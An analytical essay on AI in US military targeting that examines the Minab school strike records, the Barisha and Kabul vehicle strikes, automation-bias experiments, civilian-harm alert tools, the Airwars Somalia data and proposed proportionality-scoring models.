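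The military could also have learned more from the strike. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen describes how the military usually assesses a noteworthy attack. It finished the first two stages, which establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally study all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. CNN's other sources said that the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and might have used the analysts' findings to avoid similar mistakes.

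The investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would remain secret at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Publication could settle questions such as whether anyone requested vetting and what Maven displayed about the site.

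### Age, origin and a duty to act

The date on a database entry can make old evidence look recent. If an analyst opens an old file in 2024, finds nothing wrong and saves it, the file may look two years old in 2026 even though its evidence dates from 2013. The repeated reviews of the Minab site could have had this effect. A target record should therefore separate details that are easy to confuse, such as the date of the evidence and the date of the last review.

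| What the record should show | Why it matters | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| When someone last saw evidence of military use | The building may have changed since | Probably before 2016 |
| When someone last reviewed the entry, and with what evidence | Rereading an old file does not update it | Several reviews after 2019 left the entry unchanged |
| Where the information came from | Copies of one judgement are not separate sources | The DIA labelled the building military, and Central Command used its data for the coordinates |
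| Any evidence against it | A commander can weigh only doubts that reach the command | An analyst's note in an unconnected tool |

How long recorded information stays reliable depends on what it describes. The location of a concrete building may be reliable for decades, its use for a few years, and the number of people inside for an hour or less. A single expiry date for the whole file would therefore be too short for the coordinates or too long for the estimate of who is inside.

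The people who approved the Minab target reportedly saw a warning and went ahead, so better records alone would not have been enough. In a second letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern about it, and why the school remained on the list for years after an analyst raised one (Kaine, 2026).

Under one possible rule, a serious warning would suspend a target until a named officer had checked it against recent evidence from outside the database. For an urgent threat, such as a launcher about to fire, a senior commander could override the suspension and record the reason. For a fixed building, the officer would have to finish the check before any attack. The rule would delay some lawful attacks, and officers under pressure might approve targets without properly checking them. But it would make a named officer responsible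 for the check, and at Minab the evidence was easy to find. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

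## Barisha and Kabul: strikes on vehicles decided under time pressure

Unlike the school at Minab, a vehicle may reach friendly troops or disappear into traffic before anyone knows who is inside. In Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, AI software reportedly spotted a van during a raid, and US aircraft attacked it within a minute or two. In Kabul in August 2021, a US team watched a car for eight hours, apparently without an AI recommendation, and then killed ten civilians.

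### A van on the road to al-Baghdadi's compound

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, who blew himself up. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's computer vision software then detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi draws on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which first made Maven's role public.

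The best timeline comes from a 2020 Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain and covered in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), an article that does not mention Maven. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with US troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept moving. NPR calculated that the driver, travelling at 15 miles per hour on an unlit road, had two or three seconds to react.

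At the same speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and would then still have been about 27 seconds from the troops. A warning at the turn would have given the driver much longer to stop. Such a warning may not have been possible, because an aircraft had to be in position, and Shabibi does not give the time of Maven's detection.

The men fled the van, and US forces fired at them again. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right hand. He said they had been working at an olive press and were driving him home by the shortest route. US forces had fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said the three men saw no such warning.

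The military maintained that the men were enemy fighters who had ignored warning shots. Its other evidence proved weak. A defence official first said the van had reportedly fired at US helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that it had not. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon reported that it could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as belligerents, "if the existing intelligence so supports", but in 2023 Central Command found no record of one.

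Central Command still considered the claims of civilian casualties "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results. On the public evidence, Barakat's account is more convincing than the military's, though no independent investigation has confirmed it.

### Detecting a van and identifying an enemy

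Maven's reported detection of a van was correct, but it did not establish whether the people inside were lawful targets or whether they intended to attack.

In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Manson compared object detection to a James Bond chase through a marketplace in which labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" pop up on the screen. The software only labels what is in front of the camera, though it sometimes does this better than people. According to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare, an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. At that stage, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The technology later improved, but a commander could not tell from a lower error rate for vehicles how often those vehicles carry fighters.

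If one vehicle in 20 on the roads around a raid carries fighters, a perfect vehicle detector will find 19 civilian vehicles for every hostile one. The commander needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as visible weapons, intercepted messages or the driver's response to a clear warning.

An alert can still influence the decision, because it makes a commander consider a vehicle that nobody had noticed. It may also help the people inside the vehicle. Without Maven, the van might have surprised the troops at close range, leaving even less time to think. A useful alert at the turn would have shown how much time was left without implying that the van was hostile, for example "vehicle, occupants unknown, about 50 seconds from troops at present speed".

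### Eight hours watching a white Corolla

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber at the city's airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, then commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further threats had arrived in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several suggested that Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Toyota Corolla.

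At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military linked to Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and the team followed the car from there. At 9:35 it reached a site that included an office of the aid group Nutrition and Education International, which employed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi. The men unloaded bags and jugs there just after 11 a.m., at about the same time as intelligence came in that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with items that analysts took for explosives.

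The car pulled into another compound at 4:51 p.m., about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a drone hit it with a missile. The team had chosen a moment when the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it, to limit harm to bystanders. They believed only two men were there.

The first compound was a good lead, since rockets were fired at the airport from there less than a day later, according to McKenzie. But the team had followed an innocent visitor away from it. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. It summarizes an inquiry by the Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and found no violation of law.

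Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It can make a long observation less reliable than a short one. For example, analysts might start with a 5 per cent chance that a car belongs to attackers, then see five actions, such as loading containers, that are just as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber. Their estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If they treat each action as twice as likely from a bomber, their estimate rises to 63 per cent.

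Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reported on an earlier Central Command investigation, parts of which The New York Times had obtained. According to a summary by the news site Truthout, analysts reported within minutes of the strike that civilians might have died, and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. McKenzie said the team found partly hidden figures moving in the compound when it went back over its footage.

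Said's review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. The team had watched the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to learn who was in the last compound.

### What each team lacked

| | Barisha | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| Known about the vehicle | A van was heading towards US troops at night, near the site of recent fighting | A white Corolla had visited a suspected Islamic State compound |
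| Known about the people | Almost nothing | Their movements for eight hours, but apparently not who they were |
| Inferred | The driver had ignored a warning and was hostile | The car held explosives for an attack on the airport |
| Changed in the last minutes | Warning shots landed just ahead of the van, which did not stop | The car entered a compound where children were present |
| Missing fact most likely to change the decision | Whether the driver would stop if given time | The driver worked for an aid group and was carrying no explosives |

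In Barisha, nobody could have looked up the men's jobs in a minute. Giving the driver longer to respond was a more realistic way to learn something about his intentions. Even then, a frightened civilian might have driven on, so failure to stop would have been weak evidence of hostility.

In Kabul, the team had more than seven hours to find out what was at the address the car reached at 9:35. McKenzie's wording, "which we now know to include" the aid group's office, suggests that the team did not know about the office at the time. Seeing the child might well have delayed the strike, but if commanders had still believed the car was a bomb meant for a crowded airport, they might have attacked it later. Evidence that the driver was an aid worker would have weakened the reason for attacking him at all.

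After both strikes, US personnel cited a second explosion as a sign that the vehicle had carried weapons or explosives. In Kabul the likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Such mistakes can corrupt the records that later tests rely on. If the military had accepted the explosion in Kabul as proof, its files would show a successful strike on a car bomb.

Said warned against drawing general lessons from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique", but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this. Two strikes cannot show how often such errors happen. Still, Barisha is a reason to doubt that the problem was confined to Kabul, because US forces there also treated a vehicle's movements as evidence of hostile intent. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the Barisha report focused on whether troops had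 acted reasonably and did not properly assess whether they had been wrong. Anyone testing a targeting system needs to know whether the troops were wrong, though a court may need to know whether they acted reasonably.

### Experiments on advice from machines

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The opposite problem, rejecting good machine advice, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the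 aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

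Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got every one wrong.

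These figures do not directly measure automation bias, because it is right to change a wrong answer after good advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

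Those percentages understate the risk when the advice is wrong, because they appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In a regression limited to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

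The cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. But the cadets' figure may greatly overstate their distrust. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent, or about 519). In that case, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

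Most encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched public switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. Officers who respond to evidence of testing could make good use of a published error rate, but a vague figure, such as the "90 per cent" reported for Lavender, could mislead them.

It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. They were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising compared with the public's 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when people had more experience with AI. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none was a serving officer making a decision that could kill someone.

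The experiment also tested only whether people make mistakes by following bad advice, not whether they overlook a danger because the software gives no alert, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. Participants in the easy rounds had a guide that settled whether an aircraft was hostile. The commander at Barisha had no such guide for the van, so even someone who resisted bad advice as well as the cadets did could have made the same decision.

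### Who gets the time that software saves?

Critics of fast targeting argue that speed removes the chance to check. Defenders reply, reasonably in principle, that software can do the slow searching and leave people more time to think. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that saves that much labour could assign some of the freed staff to look for mistakes.

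But it could also attack more targets. A team that needs 60 minutes to prepare a target and 10 to check it can handle about nine in a ten-hour day. If software cuts the preparation to 5 minutes, the team can spend an hour checking each of nine targets, or keep the 10-minute check and handle 40. If it handles 40 and the share of mistakes stays the same, it will make more than four times as many. The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender and the pace of the first day in Iran suggest that armies under pressure tend to choose more targets.

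In dynamic targeting, the team may not control how long it has to decide. At Barisha, the van was going to reach the troops whether its passengers were fighters or labourers. With the van moving at 15 miles per hour, software that spotted it 500 metres earlier would have given the team about 75 more seconds, enough for a warning that the driver could understand. Faster detection could protect civilians in a case like this if the commander used the extra time to find out more before firing.

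The deadline in Kabul was different because it existed only if the car held a bomb. At 40 miles per hour, the car could have reached the airport in about three minutes, and hitting it on the way might have killed people in the street. As the team became more certain about the bomb, it thought it had less time to question that belief. McKenzie said both that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the team lacked time to study the pattern of life, meaning the normal routines of the people it was watching.

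More hours of the same observation probably would not have solved this. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One such procedure would be to assign someone, from the first hour, to look for an innocent explanation, starting with the addresses the car had visited. Another would be to restart the search for civilians whenever a vehicle stops somewhere new. At 4:51 p.m., someone would then have been checking the compound for civilians while the rest of the team watched the car.

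## Somalia, and software that searches for civilians near a target

In Kabul, a child was visible on the drone video two minutes before launch, and nobody on the US team noticed. Software that searched the same video only for people near the target might have detected the child. Such software is the strongest argument for AI in targeting, and officers have argued for AI in targeting more generally for years. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, Thorne (2020), a US Air Force officer, wrote that AI would help troops identify targets and analysts predict collateral damage. Thorne repeats an example from Lucas Kunce, a Marine whose team mistook a civilian holding a shoe for someone throwing a grenade and killed him.

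The closest thing to a public test of whether AI has reduced civilian harm comes from Somalia, where Airwars compared US strikes before and after Project Maven arrived and found no evidence of a reduction.

### Four alerts

The most detailed proposal appears in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), published by CNA, a research organisation that has studied civilian harm for the US military since the Iraq war. Larry Lewis also urged the Pentagon to check its casualty estimates against results. The paper draws on about 2,000 real incidents, in most of which nobody had expected the harm. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, the supposed target was itself civilian, although the military had assumed that civilians were dying because they were close to a genuine target.

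Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four kinds of alert.

| Alert | What it would use | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians entering the area | Live video | A person or car that arrives while the crew is watching the target | People under a roof or outside the camera's view |
| Change since the collateral damage estimate | The images behind the estimate and newer ones | Extra vehicles beside a building, which may mean that people have moved in | Arrivals that leave no visible trace |
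| Swapped target | Tracking video | A civilian car that the crew has started following by mistake | A car that was civilian from the start, as in Kabul |
| Protected symbols | Video or photographs | A red cross or red crescent that the crew has overlooked | A clinic with no symbol, or with one too worn to recognise |

The first alert addresses one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone crews often zoom in on the target just before they fire, so they lose sight of the street around it. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view first. Software could monitor the edges of the picture while the crew watches the middle. The alert has to come early enough for the crew to stop the attack or steer the missile away.

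The second alert would fill a gap in the US method for estimating collateral damage. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military had no standard tool for checking whether anything had changed between the estimate and the attack.

These are mostly proposals. The techniques existed in 2022, but the only field tests Lewis and Ilachinski mention are Australian experiments with recognising protected symbols. They say the experiments showed the function was useful, but they give no detection rate or number of false alarms.

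They also consider whether AI could have helped in Kabul. An alert about the child might have given the military more time, especially if it had automatically paused the attack. A map of civilian sites might have shown that the car had stopped at an aid group's office. The military routinely counted visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against a vehicle, but had no similar process for innocent stops. These ideas are plausible, but it is easy to design an alert for an accident once its cause is known. The military could test the idea by running a detector on the Kabul video, on video from other strikes, and on many hours of uneventful footage to see how often it raises a false alarm.

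### Palantir's collateral concern check

Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, demonstrated a related tool in Washington in June 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir's "collateral concern check" searches for civilian sites within a certain distance of a proposed target. The user chooses the distance and the data, which always include the military's no-strike list. Commanders can add other sources and repeat the check at several stages.

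A search like this doesn't need AI. Target Workbench, a Palantir program that the US Air Force uses, includes AI as an option. The AI can look for signs of civilians in aid workers' reports, news, photographs and social media that staff would struggle to read in time. Staff confirm or reject each finding, and later checks can include the confirmed ones. Palantir also sees potential in adding phone locations because the no-strike list can be out of date, but phone locations have the weaknesses described in the section on Gaza. Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* advertises warnings about the "decay time of intelligence". Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike.

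The check could catch a hospital that appears in one database but not in the one the planner was using. It is less helpful when it finds nothing, because if a search within 300 metres returns no schools, there may be none, or the sources may not cover that district. A commander should therefore see which sources the program searched, how old they were and whether they cover the area. A weapon that can injure people 400 metres away also needs a search wider than 300 metres.

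The magazine reports a demonstration, which can show that the program runs a search and displays the results, but not how many civilian sites it misses. Measuring that would require surveying a real district on foot and comparing the survey with the search results. Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of the company's latest message. When asked about Somalia, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians, but the published remarks include no measurements.

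David Deptula, the retired general who criticised strict casualty limits, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces such tools. But he wouldn't use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and key commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, thinks AI may help militaries improve their record, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to examine an area thoroughly. The first day of the Iran war suggests that Spink's worry applies to large campaigns too.

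### What Airwars counted

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published journalist Namir Shabibi's analysis of the Somalia strikes, which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Following Katrina Manson's book, Shabibi dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, at an airbase in Baledogle where US special forces were stationed. The counts below cover the two years on either side of that date. They come from a summary of the Intercept article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the first two.

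| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The strikes are "alleged", so they can include attacks that the United States never confirmed. The minimum is the low end of a range. For example, Airwars' *Somalia*, its list of US actions in 2018, gives the civilian deaths from a strike that December as "0-1", which would add nothing to a minimum.

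Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and without that information Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher average toll per strike. Maven may have contributed to the 35 deaths even if it made no strike more dangerous, because one of its purposes was to find more targets.

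The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur roughly one time in four. Allowing for chance, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall in risk of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Shabibi is right that they provide no evidence of a reduction, but they cannot rule out a small one.

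### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that US forces had mostly been limited to targeting suspected al-Shabaab members who threatened the United States, but could now kill anyone they judged to be a member. The new rules also required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. Shabibi's article adds that lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

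Looser rules could hide the benefit of software. Suppose 10 per cent of strikes harmed civilians under the old rules, and 25 per cent would have done so under the new ones without the tool. A tool that prevented a fifth of the harmful strikes would reduce that to 20 per cent. Anyone comparing the two periods would see the rate double and might blame the tool.

The increase in strikes also began before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number a year earlier, in a report archived by Airwars. Almost all of that year came before Maven or in its first weeks.

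Airwars could examine this further with its existing records by splitting the earlier period at March 2017. If the share of harmful strikes had already risen to one in five before December, Maven could not have caused that rise. The test would be weak because it would split 64 strikes into two smaller groups, but it would be better than combining strikes made under two sets of rules.

The comparison's end date also matters. Airwars found that civilian harm from airstrikes in Somalia fell significantly from 2020, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. A comparison that included the four years after Maven's arrival might make the software look better, though it would not show that the software was responsible. The exact date separating the periods before and after Maven could also make a difference. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage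 of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a disputed drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017, the month Maven arrived.

The recorded death toll also depends on how many victims investigators found. In September 2020 Common Dreams cited an Airwars minimum of 71 civilians killed since 2007. The minimum for the four years in the new analysis is 104, so Airwars must have added or reclassified cases since. Careful recorders should revise their counts as evidence comes in, but the revisions could distort the comparison if later investigators concentrated on one period. The Nation reported that Amnesty International interviewed survivors of alleged US strikes and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Amnesty's researchers could investigate only one region, Lower Shabelle, so strikes elsewhere may have seemed less harmful only because nobody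 could interview survivors there.

Investigators also have to decide who carried out a strike. Horn Diplomat reports that a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 classed only 14 as "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces over nearly the same period. The UN may have defined its categories differently, but such a large difference could substantially change the earlier rate.

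The military's figures are no better for this purpose. The Intercept (2020) reports that by early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Some of the gap comes from disputes over who was a civilian. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the military classed a dead person as a terrorist although that person apparently had no association with al-Shabaab.

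### Which Maven, and in how many strikes?

The version of Maven that reached Somalia in 2017 was early computer vision software for finding people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Palantir took over as the main technology partner after Google withdrew in 2018. The Somalia comparison therefore does not test the collateral concern check, or the alerts that CNA proposed four years later.

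Manson writes that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars, and Manson writes that the risks of making mistakes there seemed lower.

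Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. If Maven informed one in ten and halved the risk to civilians in those strikes, the share of strikes harming civilians would fall only from 20 to 19 per cent, far too small a change to notice. If Maven somewhat increased the risk in those strikes, that change would also be too small to notice.

### Records that could separate the causes

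Comparisons over time can be useful when people keep better records. Commanders in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, and CNA analysts studied the incidents for patterns. They found, for example, that crews had become more careful about bombing compounds but were still attacking groups of people outdoors. Commanders clarified the guidance, and harm from airstrikes fell. Lewis and Ilachinski report that changes like this reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. The rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so fewer operations alone would not explain the improvement.

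Analysts found from the same records that one safety measure had led to more harm overall. Forces had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but this took away one of the only ways troops had to warn approaching drivers. An alert for nearby civilians could also backfire, for instance if crews stopped looking for people themselves.

To measure what a tool contributes, a military would need a record of each strike with at least the following:

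- which tool and version the crew used, what it displayed, and when
- what the crew did in response, including any attack that they cancelled or postponed
- the rules in force, the type of target, the place, the time of day and the time available
- what an investigation later found about civilian harm, using the same effort whether or not the crew had the tool

Some of this information already exists. The Pulitzer Center (2023) published an account of the Pentagon's investigation into the 2018 strike that killed the woman and child. But a comparison also needs records of strikes that apparently went well.

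Analysts could then match strikes made with the tool to similar ones made without it. Suppose crews use the tool mostly in towns, where 20 of 100 strikes with it harm civilians, and rarely in the desert, where 5 of 100 strikes without it do. Without matching, the tool would seem to make strikes about four times as dangerous. But if 30 of 100 strikes in similar towns harm civilians without the tool, it may have reduced the number of such strikes by a third. Matching can still fail if crews use the tool when something worries them and nobody records the worry.

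Strikes without Maven are becoming hard to find for comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The military could instead give one function, such as the alert for people entering the area, to a randomly chosen half of the crews as it introduces the software. It could also run the alert on recorded video, which avoids the problem of the program detecting a child during a real attack without alerting the crew.

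Such a study would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of harmful strikes. The two Somalia periods contain 217 strikes in total. Death tolls are even harder to compare, because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers a Pentagon report on attacks in Yemen in 2025, two of which killed more civilians than Airwars' minimum estimate for all 217 strikes in Somalia.

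*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia by early December 2026. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

### A lower average and a single house

Suppose that a good trial finally shows that an alert halves the share of harmful strikes, from 20 to 10 per cent. A commander is considering an attack on a house at night, and the alert has detected nobody nearby. The trial consisted of equal numbers of daytime strikes on roads and night strikes on houses:

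| | Harmful strikes without the alert | Harmful strikes with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Roads by day | 30% | 10% |
| Houses at night | 10% | 10% |
| All strikes | 20% | 10% |

The alert improved results only on roads, where the camera could see people arriving, and made no difference at the house. The commander would learn more from knowing whether anyone had watched the doors that evening than from the overall result.

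Reporting results for each type of strike would help, but the commander would still need recent evidence about this building. An alert that relies on an overhead camera may not provide it.

A bad recommendation can also lead to a strike that harms nobody. If software labels an abandoned farmhouse a command post and a crew destroys it, nobody dies and the average death toll per strike falls, although the target was wrong. To judge the recommendation, a reviewer has to check the evidence that supported it at the time, including the evidence that the building was a military target.

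## Computer models that score proportionality itself

The software in the earlier sections supplies facts or forecasts, and a commander still has to decide whether the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Some researchers have designed programs that would help with that comparison or make it. Such a program needs a way to put numbers on harm and advantage, and a rule for comparing them. The three designs below are academic proposals, and none of the papers reports a test on real strikes.

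### A formula with a missing number

The most complete design comes from Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They wrote it for autonomous weapons, but a commander could also use one part of it alone, as a "proportionality adviser". It has six steps:

1. List the available attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery.
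2. Remove any attack aimed at an unlawful target.
3. Predict the possible results of each remaining attack, with their probabilities.
4. Give each result one score for military advantage and another for the welfare of civilians.
5. Multiply each score by the probability of the result, and add up the products to get an expected score.
6. Apply the legal tests.

Machine learning may perform much of the first five steps. The legal tests are explicit rules, so a reviewer can see why an attack passed or failed. In the proportionality test, a coefficient called *p* marks the boundary between acceptable and excessive harm.

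The printed formula for this test appears to contain a mistake. An attack passes if

*expected military advantage ≤ p × expected civilian welfare*

A higher welfare score means less harm, so that side of the formula makes sense. But an attack becomes harder to pass as its military advantage grows, and an attack with no military value would pass easily. Zurek and colleagues describe *p* in the text as the ratio that separates excessive from acceptable harm, so they probably intended something like this:

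*expected civilian harm ≤ p × expected military advantage*

Suppose destroying an enemy headquarters scores 100 points for military advantage, and we measure harm in civilian deaths. The attack has a 96 per cent chance of killing 50 civilians and a 4 per cent chance of setting off hidden ammunition and killing 800. The expected harm is 48 + 32, or 80 deaths. The attack passes if *p* is 1 death per point, which sets the limit at 100 deaths, but the same attack fails if *p* is 0.5, which sets the limit at 50.

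Changing the probability threshold, *t*, can also reverse the verdict. The program counts only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening, meaning those whose probability exceeds *t*. If *t* is 5 per cent, the program leaves out the explosion and the expected harm falls to 48 deaths.

| Value of *p* | Limit | Explosion included (80 deaths) | Explosion ignored (48 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 deaths | Pass | Pass |
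| 0.5 | 50 deaths | Fail | Pass |

Zurek and colleagues do not give a value for *p* or *t*. The scores in step 4 could come from a formula based on the weapon and the people nearby, or from a model trained on results that human annotators have scored. Zurek and colleagues consider this scoring the main technical and moral difficulty, and probably the most controversial part of their design.

Two of the rules can also produce a wrong result together. One keeps only the attack with the best ratio of advantage to harm, and the other removes attacks that fall short of the commander's minimum aims. If a small attack has the best ratio but falls short of those aims, the program will report that no lawful attack can meet them, even if a larger attack would have met them and passed the proportionality test.

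The paper includes no experiments and cites a 2022 conference paper for experiments on some of the tests. Such experiments can show whether a program applies its rules correctly, but not which value of *p* is right.

### Flags for an attack on enemy software

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model that assesses only the harm from attacking an enemy's AI system, for instance with malware that disables a command network sharing computers with civilian services. The inputs include the type of system, the method of attack, and how long the disruption would last and how far it would spread. Users also enter the severity and probability of civilian harm. The model stores all this in an ontology (a structured list of concepts and the links between them), and a reasoning program applies rules to it.

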